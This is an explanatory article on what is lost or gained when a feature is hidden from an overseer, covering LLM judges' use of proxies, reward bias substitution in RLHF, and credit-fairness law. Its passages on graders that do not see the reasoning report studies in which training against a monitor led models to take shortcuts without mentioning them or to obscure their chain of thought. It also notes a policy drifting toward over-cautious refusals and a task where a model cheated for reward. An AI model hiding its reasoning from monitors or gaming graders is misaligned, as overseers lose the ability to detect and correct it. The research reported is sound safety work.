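Claude relied too little on predictive fields when the researchers gave them certain names. The prompt contained no examples in these tests, so the researchers compared the models' reliance with the true rule for calculating risk. When the proxies were named after biomarkers, Claude's reliance was close to that rule in two of three tests. When the same numbers were given names related to neighbourhood and occupation, its reliance fell 10 to 12 points below the rule. Claude may have been cautious about socially sensitive fields.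 Wu and Xiao also point out that some of the new names, such as "community health index", suggest that a higher number means less need, whereas higher numbers in the prompt were defined as greater severity.

The prompted models gave weight to proxies that didn't help predict the labels, which an ideal trained overseer would ignore. They did this even when given correct examples.

Part of the reason seems to be that the models treated a higher number as a sign of greater need. Wu and Xiao tested this by dividing each proxy into four categories and labelling them with either "level 1" to "level 4" or arbitrary two-letter codes. The information was the same under both sets of labels. The table shows reliance, in percentage points, on proxies that predicted nothing.

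| Model | Original numbers | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

All four models relied less on arbitrary codes than on ordered levels, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. Every model except Qwen also relied much less on four levels than on exact numbers. A designer can easily run the same test by replacing an income band or a neighbourhood deprivation score with arbitrary codes and checking whether the judge's decisions change. Using the codes permanently would also make it harder for the judge to use any real information the order contains.

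A model's accuracy does not show how much it relies on the proxies. In one test with 12 fields, the models' reliance differed by 16.7 points, while their accuracy differed by only about 2. Adding more fields made the ranking task harder for Claude, but its reliance on the proxies rose or fell depending on how much the other fields overlapped.

The simulation linked group membership to higher numbers, but real fields may not have such a link. Wu and Xiao therefore also tested Claude on records of real diabetes patients. Claude chose which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's insurer and how they came to be admitted, neither of which has a natural order. Replacing these with values typical of the other racial group changed the probability of choosing the patient by only 0.2 points on average, which was not clearly different from the reference.

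Claude did respond to the insurer in a further test, in which the researchers made Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, predict greater risk. When they changed a patient's insurer from a private company to Medicaid, Claude's probability of choosing that patient rose by 40.3 points, while the rule supported an increase of only 10.4.

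## What happens when a model is trained against the overseer

Training against an overseer makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely, so even a proxy that hardly affects the scores of existing answers can become common in new ones. A resume, by contrast, stays the same whichever hobbies a judge prefers.

### From a weak proxy to a strong habit

Developers usually penalise a policy for drifting too far from the model they started with. The best policy under this penalty has a known form. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r$ is the reward, the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

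$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose a stock phrase appears in half of the starting model's answers, has nothing to do with their quality and earns 0.2 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 7.4, and the phrase ends up in 88% of answers. Anyone who had tested the reward model on existing answers might have dismissed a bias of 0.2 points as negligible.

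In the earlier example, labellers gave long answers 2 extra points, and a reward model without access to length gave answers with bullet points 1.6 extra points instead. The table uses the same formula to show the effect of hiding length on the policy's answers after training with $\beta = 0.5$. It assumes that the starting model's answers have the same mix of lengths and bullet points as the example's dataset.

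| Policy | Long answers | Answers with bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% |
| Trained with length visible to the reward model | 98% | 89% |
| Trained with length hidden | 87% | 96% |

Hiding length from the overseer does little to stop answers from growing longer, because training favours answers with bullet points, and most of the starting model's answers with bullet points were long. It also makes bullet points more common. These results assume ideal training. A real run may change the answers much less, or the policy may learn to put bullet points in short answers.

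### When one shortcut replaces another

Researchers training image classifiers had already seen pressure move from one feature to another. For *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues made pictures of cars and trained classifiers to tell urban types, such as sedans, from country types, such as trucks. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. An ordinary classifier was right 97.6% of the time on pictures like these. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were.

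The researchers then tried four methods that use labels to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut. When the methods had labels only for the background, all four made the classifier more dependent on the object. The drop in accuracy caused by a misleading object rose from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. With labels only for the object, the drop caused by a misleading background rose from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2. Labels for both shortcuts reduced both drops but somewhat lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

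The pictures did not change while the classifier learned. If an overseer learns from biased labels and a policy then trains against it, the shift can happen twice, first in the overseer's weights and then in the policy's answers.

### Reward bias substitution

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study how a policy's answers shift when a developer corrects a reward model's scores for an unwanted feature it favours, such as length. Other unwanted features often correlate with length and also raise the score, so training may push the policy towards those instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

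They classify the outcome of a correction by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They check whether the average true quality of the answers changed, and whether any unwanted feature other than the corrected one changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
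| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because the answers did improve. The outcome can also depend on the data a developer uses to estimate the bias. For example, a length correction fitted to human preferences may fall in a different cell of the table from one fitted to an LLM judge's preferences.

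The definition of contamination is broader than the name suggests because it counts a change in either direction. If a correction for length also made the policy less sycophantic, that would count as contamination, even though few developers would object. The average can also stay the same while the feature becomes much more common in some answers and rarer in others.

### A penalty on long answers

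Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in ordinary training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series as the reward model. Llama wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. They did twelve training runs, with four random seeds for each penalty.

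They then measured the trained policies' accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with free-form answers. For each TriviaQA answer, the policy also stated the probability that the answer was right. The AUC in the last row measures how well these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
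| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The strongest penalty shortened the answers as intended and left the MMLU score unchanged. But the policy got many more quiz questions wrong, its confidence rose slightly, and that confidence became a less reliable indicator of which answers were right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

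Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as a harmful substitution of confidence for length. Their explanation is plausible, because earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence and can score a correct answer lower for hedging. Hedging also takes extra words, so a penalty on length discourages it further.

The evidence that confidence was the substitute is weaker than the evidence of harm. Average confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from the drop in accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change, though they suggest a regression that could test this. If that preference did not drive it, overcorrection would fit the results about as well. Results also varied considerably across the four seeds, and the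 confidence interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

Besides removing a bias, the strongest penalty pushed the answers well below their original length, which is when the clear damage appeared. Training without a penalty had lengthened the answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256. The 4-point penalty brought the average back to roughly its starting length, and the losses at that strength were small enough to be due to chance.

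Other results suggest that the training pressure might affect features other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same kind of penalty, in which the policy drifted towards over-cautious refusals. They also cite an audit of the Skywork reward model that tested 17 features and found 10 that the model rewarded but a stronger LLM judge disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words and made-up quotations from officials.

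Sycophancy was another candidate. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A reward for brevity might therefore encourage endorsement. In the training runs, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. The starting model already did this 65% of the time, which left less room for an increase. Abandoning a correct answer is also a different kind of sycophancy from taking someone's side in a conflict.

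### Why a test on fixed answers cannot settle it

Before using a corrected reward model, a developer would normally test it on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call audit data. The developer might check that the model's scores no longer rise with length and that better answers still rank first. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed from the audit data can reliably tell success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer.

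The proof uses three abstract features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, but only quality has value. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the audit data, the three features are uncorrelated. A developer then uses the corrected reward to train one of four starting models, which differ only in how the features are correlated in their own answers.

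Rewarding length also raises whatever accompanies length in the starting model's answers. When the correction removes that reward, the policy loses these side effects. With features that each have a variance of 1, and confidence and quality uncorrelated with each other, the changes are

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Corr}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Corr}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}$$

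The table sets $\beta$ to 1. The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall. Here the correlation is negative, so confidence rises, as it did in the experiment.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
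| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so any score computed from them is the same too. Adding more answers to the audit data, or measuring more features of them, would not help, because the missing information is about what the starting model writes.

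Tests that only check rankings also miss changes of scale. If a correction doubled every reward, each pair of answers would keep its order, but training would change as if $\beta$ had been halved. The policy would move further from the starting model, which could make it better or worse.

The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting model. If they did, a developer who knows $\beta$ could estimate the trained policy's behaviour by weighting each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Lamparth and colleagues accept this but warn that the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

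Audit scores are still informative in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study that trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and used each to improve a policy. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the policy's results was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning. A developer could reasonably use such a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but could not tell from it whether a particular correction had worked.

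### What evidence would be enough

To identify the outcome, the developer needs answers from both policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. The developer then measures the average change in true quality and in each of the other unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that these measurements identify the outcome. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by these quantities.

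The measurements are harder to make because the developer needs a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's biases, and a list of features to watch. Lamparth and colleagues recommend listing at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two starting models from different families. Developers who can't do full training can do a short run instead, or have the reward model pick the best of many answers. A test that found no substitution would rule it out only among the listed features.

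### Published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length. For each question, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best one, both with and without the correction. This is a mild form of training pressure because it selects among existing answers without changing the model that writes them.

One correction, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, plots reward against length for a large set of answers and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval questions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools the answers to all the questions, but the reward model only chooses between answers to the same question, so the table shows the average correlation within each question. The win rate compares the chosen answers with those chosen by the uncorrected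 reward model, adjusting for length, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

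All four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. One possible reason is that some questions call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores. The trend pooled across questions would then exaggerate how much length helps within a single question, and subtracting it would penalise long answers too much.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same correction left all five reward models favouring longer answers. This may be because harder problems have longer answers and lower scores, so the correction rewards length. One reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after the correction.

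The other correction estimates a direction in the reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. On AlpacaEval, this brought the within-question correlation closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the choices of four. The Allen Institute model's choices got worse, with a win rate of 46.2%. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison had helped develop the better-performing method. The researchers also ran Huang and colleagues' method at its default strength, although users can adjust it.

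The effects on win rates were small and were not closely related to the remaining length bias. For example, the Skywork model with the strongest new preference for short answers had one of the better results. Nobody measured confidence, sycophancy or other features of the chosen answers, so the losses could be due to overcorrection or substitution. But the re-test shows that a correction can pass the test it was designed for and still make a reward model's choices worse.

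Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. They found that none reported enough evidence to establish success by their standard. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test. Twelve others reported that the trained policy's answers had improved, but did not measure a full set of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a trained policy's answers. Many of these methods may work well, but their developers have not ruled out substitution.

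### How far this applies to hidden features

These experiments correct for length rather than hiding it from the reward model, so they are only indirect evidence about hiding a feature. They probably exaggerate the danger in one respect, because a length penalty rewards shorter answers, whereas a reward model that can't see a feature doesn't directly reward or penalize it. The redaction guarantee also still holds during training. If developers trained an agent against a monitor that, like Claude Code's, doesn't receive the agent's explanations, the agent would gain nothing directly by making them more persuasive, and any training pressure would act on its commands.

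In another respect, hiding length from a reward model is riskier than subtracting it after training. A reward model trained without length learns to use proxies for it, as it did with bullet points, so the policy trains against an overseer that already rewards those proxies. Subtracting length from a finished reward model doesn't change its other weights.

The theorem applies to hidden features almost unchanged. Length is uncorrelated with the other features in the proof's audit data, so a reward model fitted to the original scores without seeing length would also learn to reward the sum of confidence and quality. The same four outcomes would follow. If confident answers from the starting model tended to be long, training would make the answers longer, even though a classifier trained on the audit data to recover length from the other features would do no better than chance. The designer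 could wrongly conclude from that classifier that there are no proxies. The designer therefore needs to test whether length is recoverable using the policy's own answers, and should repeat the test as training changes them.

Whether the problem arises depends on what the policy controls. Scoring an application does not change the applicant's race. Authorship is more vulnerable because a policy can change its style. The judges in the medical study preferred their own answers even when they were not shown who wrote each answer. A policy trained against one of those judges would be rewarded for whatever traits lead the judge to prefer its own writing, and might come to write more like the judge. This is an inference from how training works. It could be tested directly by training one policy against an overseer that sees the feature and another against an overseer that does not, then comparing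 what they write.

### Graders that do not see the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers or a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. But if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may become a less reliable record of what the model is doing. OpenAI showed in 2025 that training a model against such a monitor can stop the monitor from detecting bad behaviour without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

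OpenAI's researchers proposed hiding the model's reasoning from the grader and scoring only the output. This is meant to keep the pressure of training off the reasoning, whereas hiding an applicant's gender is meant to prevent unfair treatment.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader removes only the direct training pressure on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on outputs alone can still change the reasoning in two ways. First, the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit it learns for its answers may spread to its reasoning. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning that comes before it, so reinforcing a high-scoring answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Although the grader doesn't see the reasoning, the answer contains information about it, much as other inputs contain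 information about a deleted attribute.

Lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) observed the effect in earlier experiments, reported in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model solved puzzles about which objects would set off a detector. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in its final explanation and left the reasoning unscored. The word became much rarer in the reasoning too, and in some runs it disappeared. That change was harmless, but the researchers saw a similar spillover in a task where the model had to cheat to succeed and an LLM judge scored its explanations.

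Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the cheating experiment was very different from ordinary training. It used a single task, the cheating needed little or no reasoning, and the model could not earn the reward honestly. The researchers had also designed the penalty to produce the effect. Success rates were 11 percentage points lower with the penalty, which Shah thought might mean that such pressure hurts performance.

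The researchers accepted these caveats but said the effect had not been hard to find. They also said a run four times as long had produced more of it, with a success rate of 87%, versus an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. That result weakens the argument about cost, although it comes from only one run. Another commenter, Tomek Korbak, expected the spillover to shrink in larger models and in models with more reasoning training.

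One remedy is to have separate models write the reasoning and the answer, so that a habit learned by one does not spread directly to the other. In the early experiments, when the researchers penalised a phrase in the output, using two models brought more of it back into the reasoning in only five of ten runs. Training on the output can also still affect the reasoning by a second route, because the answer depends on the reasoning. Drori and colleagues added a remedy for this second route, and report that the two remedies can make the reasoning easier to monitor and improve task performance, compared with ordinary training.

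## What is lost when the feature is hidden

Most of the hidden features discussed so far should never count, but some features, such as a response's length, are informative for only some decisions. Someone who asks when something happened just wants the date, while someone who asks how vaccines work may learn more from three paragraphs than from one. An overseer that gives length no weight treats both questions the same way.

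### When a longer answer is better

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured what is lost when length is hidden from a reward model in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 human preferences between answers to open-ended questions. One model had no correction for length. For another, they balanced the training pairs so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. They also tested Odin, a method that learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. Their own method, ALBM, keeps the length score but multiplies it by a weight that the model predicts from the question. The table compares each model's choices with people's.

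| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing the data and discarding the length score each more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. Some increase was unavoidable, since a model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on those pairs. Bu and colleagues also sorted the pairs by which answer people chose rather than by whether the question needed a long answer. Overall accuracy is a better measure of what was lost, and it fell by about 3 points with balanced data and 4 with Odin.

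Whether that is a real loss depends on the labels. If people chose some long answers because padding impressed them, a reward model that ranks those answers lower may be more correct. Correcting for length also does not always reduce accuracy. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) reports that subtracting the trend in reward against length raised performance on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Length may predict people's preferences in WebGPT better than it predicts the right answer in RewardBench.

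Bu and colleagues then trained policies against the four reward models and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the policy trained without a correction. The policy trained on the balanced-data model wrote answers about half as long as the uncorrected policy's, and it won 25% of the comparisons and lost 45%. The Odin policy was nearly even with the uncorrected one. The ALBM policy won 37% and lost 28%, with answers about 13% shorter. GPT-4o may favour long answers, which would make the shorter ones look worse than they are, but that can't explain why the ALBM policy won more often than it lost.

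In four further tests, on other datasets or with other base models, ALBM always beat the two simpler corrections, but it was less accurate than the uncorrected model in three. Still, letting the weight on length vary with the question seems to avoid much of the damage, and a designer who has hidden length from the overseer can't vary its weight.

### When the same evidence means different things

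A group attribute can change how one should interpret other evidence. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin falls below 130 grams per litre in men and 120 in women who are not pregnant. A reading of 125 is normal for a woman but low for a man. A monitor that checks blood tests without knowing the patient's sex has to use the same cut-off for everyone, so it will either raise false alarms about healthy women or miss anaemic men.

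Hiding an attribute can also harm the group that the designer wants to protect. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022), a law review article about credit pricing, simulates a lender that predicts default from whether the borrower went to college. In the simulation, able people are more likely to attend college and less likely to default. Ability is equally common in every group, but discrimination in admissions keeps some minority applicants out. The lender predicted higher default risk for minority borrowers when it didn't know their race, and its predictions for the groups became more similar when it did.

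An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 90% of borrowers are white and 10% are minorities. In each group, half the borrowers have high ability and default 10% of the time, while the other half have lower ability and default 30% of the time. Among white borrowers, 80% of those with high ability and 20% of those with lower ability went to college. Discrimination halves these rates for minority borrowers, to 40% and 10%.

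| Borrower | True default rate | Prediction without race |
|---|---|---|
| White, college | 14% | 14% |
| Minority, college | 14% | 14% |
| White, no college | 26% | 25.4% |
| Minority, no college | 22% | 25.4% |

A missing degree is weaker evidence against a minority borrower, because discrimination may be the reason for it. The blind lender can't take this into account, just as French firms couldn't make allowances for career gaps on anonymous CVs. The true default rate is 20% for both groups, but the blind lender predicts an average of 22.6% for minority borrowers and 19.7% for white borrowers.

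Gillis adds that when most of the training data come from white borrowers, a blind model mostly learns what each input means for them. The practical effect varies. Ceccon and colleagues left the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely, which should do great harm if the inputs mean something very different for that group. The gap between the groups in how often the models correctly identified favourable cases grew significantly in only two of eight comparisons, from 0.08 to 0.21 between men and women in the income data and from 0.01 to 0.06 in the chest X-rays.

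### Proxies that carry information of their own

A designer who worries about proxies may want to delete them too. This loses nothing if a proxy matters only because it signals the hidden feature, as bullet points did in the example of long answers. But other proxies are also somewhat relevant to quality, so deleting them removes information the overseer could use.

Take the same labellers, who add 2 points to every long answer, but replace the bullet points with worked examples. These also appear in 90% of long answers and 10% of short ones, but they help the reader and deserve 1 point. A reward model that can't see length will give a worked example

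$$1 + 2 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 2.6 \text{ points}$$

Only 1 of these 2.6 points is deserved. If length were an input, the model would give worked examples 1 point and length 2, and the designer could average length out. With length hidden, the designer can't tell from the data how to divide the points. Keeping worked examples leaves in 1.6 undeserved points, and deleting them loses 1 deserved point, so deleting them does less harm here. If the labellers' bonus for length had been only 1 point, the undeserved part would have been 0.8, and keeping worked examples would have been better.

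Zip codes are the standard example of a proxy for race, but Gillis points out that they probably also help lenders predict default, since property markets differ from place to place. She thinks that in most cases nobody can separate what a variable reveals about a protected trait from the other information it carries.

Deleting everything that correlates strongly with the trait would not help much either. Gillis tried this on mortgage applications from Boston, with simulated default rates, by removing race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not close. It narrowed partly because the model had less information to tell any borrowers apart, so all its predictions moved closer together. Most of the inputs that lenders use correlate with some protected trait, so a lender that kept deleting them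 would end up charging nearly everyone the same price.

### Auditing without the attribute

An employer that deletes gender from all its records can no longer check how its overseer treats women. Researchers could measure bias in tests of race-blind charging and rubric-based admissions only because they knew, or could control, the attribute hidden from the decision-maker.

An auditor who doesn't have the attribute can guess it from other information. In their survey of fairness research with missing demographic data, Wang and colleagues warn that a weak or mistaken proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is. Both errors can occur with the same lender. Suppose it approves 30% of applicants from one neighbourhood and 70% of those from elsewhere, regardless of group. Groups A and B are equally large, and 20% of A and 80% of B live in the neighbourhood. It would approve 62% of A and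 38% of B, a gap of 24 percentage points.

An auditor who assumes that everyone in the neighbourhood belongs to B, and everyone else to A, will classify 80% of applicants correctly but report a gap of 40 points. Another auditor guesses from surnames and also classifies 80% of each group correctly, but with mistakes that are unrelated to where people live. This auditor will report a gap of about 14 points, because each guessed group includes members of the other. Dividing by 0.6 would recover the true gap, but the auditor can learn that factor only by checking the guesses against a sample of people whose group is known.

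### Giving the feature to a separate auditor

A common compromise is to withhold the feature from the overseer and let a separate auditor keep it. An employer might store each applicant's gender in a separate file, under a code number. The overseer scores the applications without this file, so the redaction guarantee still holds. The auditor then uses the code numbers to match the scores to the file, and can compare scores by gender, test how well the remaining inputs predict gender, and retrain the overseer with gender included to see which weights change.

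Developers can also hide a feature of text from an AI overseer but keep it for checks. For example, they can hide authors' names from an LLM judge, then use the names to check whether the judge favors its own writing. Claude Code's monitor doesn't see the full transcript, so it can't tell whether an agent found a job's identifier or made it up, but a reviewer who does see it could.

But finding a problem is not enough to fix it. If an auditor tells the college-based lender that its predictions are too high for minority borrowers without degrees, the obvious remedy is to give a missing degree less weight for those borrowers. The lender can't do that without knowing which borrowers are minorities. The attribute can also influence the overseer through the audit. A designer who keeps dropping inputs until the auditor reports a smaller gap has used the attribute to choose the overseer's inputs,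 even though it isn't one of them.

### What the law permits

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. *Consumer Credit in the Age of AI* notes that European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Hiding the trait mainly protects against claims of disparate treatment.

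A law may forbid the use of an informative trait. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by marital status, although Gillis thinks it could affect the risk of default. Greater accuracy would not excuse a lender that used it. When lenders must ignore a real difference in risk, lower-risk borrowers subsidise higher-risk ones. Legislators can believe that a trait is relevant and still ban it if they consider that subsidy fair for the sake of equal treatment.

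In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a new rule that changed how the same act applies to lending outcomes. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page explains that the rule removed the "effects test" from the regulation and stated that the act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The rule also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. It took effect on 21 July, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by a consumer law organisation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation. If they do, the act will regulate the information lenders use much more than the outcomes of their decisions.

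The European Union has meanwhile made it easier to look for bias. Its AI Act already let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Since 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has extended this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, on the ground that preventing discrimination is a substantial public interest. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed allowing such processing whenever it was necessary, but lawmakers restored the requirement that it be strictly necessary.

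*Article 4a* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets the conditions. An organisation may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It has to restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The article covers data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. It does not cover sex and age, so using them does not require this special permission.

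These conditions suit an internal auditor. But they forbid access by other parties, which may make it hard to use an outside auditor, and a later audit may require new data. The extended permission creates no duty to check for bias. Such a duty does exist for high-risk systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment postponed the obligations for many of them to 2027 and 2028.

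### Whether rules about inputs can work

Gillis argues that regulating predictive models by their inputs is a mistake, which the paper calls the "input fallacy". Under traditional discrimination law, the question is whether a trait caused a decision, but a machine-learning model is built to exploit correlations, including those with proxies. Gillis used the other variables in the Boston data to predict whether a borrower was above or below the local median age (AUC 0.84) and the borrower's marital status (AUC 0.90). Forbidding proxies as well as the traits themselves would require someone to identify every proxy.

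That leaves a list of approved inputs, which Gillis thinks could entrench disadvantage. If a regulator allowed only traditional inputs, people with little credit history would still struggle to borrow. Conventional credit scores count mortgage payments but may miss rent paid on time, a more common record among minority borrowers. She cites a CFPB finding that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower on the approved loans. Gillis would rather regulators test the prices a model gives different groups.

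In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett and colleagues defend input rules. They argue that policies aimed at outcomes may permit illegitimate discrimination, or require corrections that courts would probably reject. Their test splits each input into a part that predicts the legitimate target, such as creditworthiness, and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with a protected trait, the decision-maker may not use the input.

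A regulator could apply this test before anyone is harmed. But Gillis replies that it is so strict that even ordinary credit inputs would probably fail. Partly relevant features, such as worked examples, show why. They would fail an equivalent test for length because they would still correlate with length after controlling for quality, and the designer would lose the point that worked examples deserve.

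The admissions study by Isley and colleagues is better evidence for input rules. When the labels were biased, a model limited to approved criteria chose a better class than one that received the full text. Gillis found that a small set of traditional inputs predicted default less accurately than the full set, but lower accuracy matters only if the recorded outcome is the one people care about. She simulated her default rates from data on which applications lenders had rejected. If those lenders were biased, some of the extra accuracy may have come from reproducing their bias. Her argument is stronger for lending than for hiring or reward models, because real defaults are a more objective record than admissions scores or preferences between answers, although lenders observe defaults only among the people they lent to.

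Testing outcomes also requires a decision about which features are relevant. Gillis proposes comparing similarly situated borrowers, so someone has to define what makes two borrowers similar. Price differences that come from income will pass the test if the definition includes income and count against the lender if it doesn't. The regulator can make this choice after seeing how the model treats each group, whereas the author of a list of approved inputs has to make it in advance.
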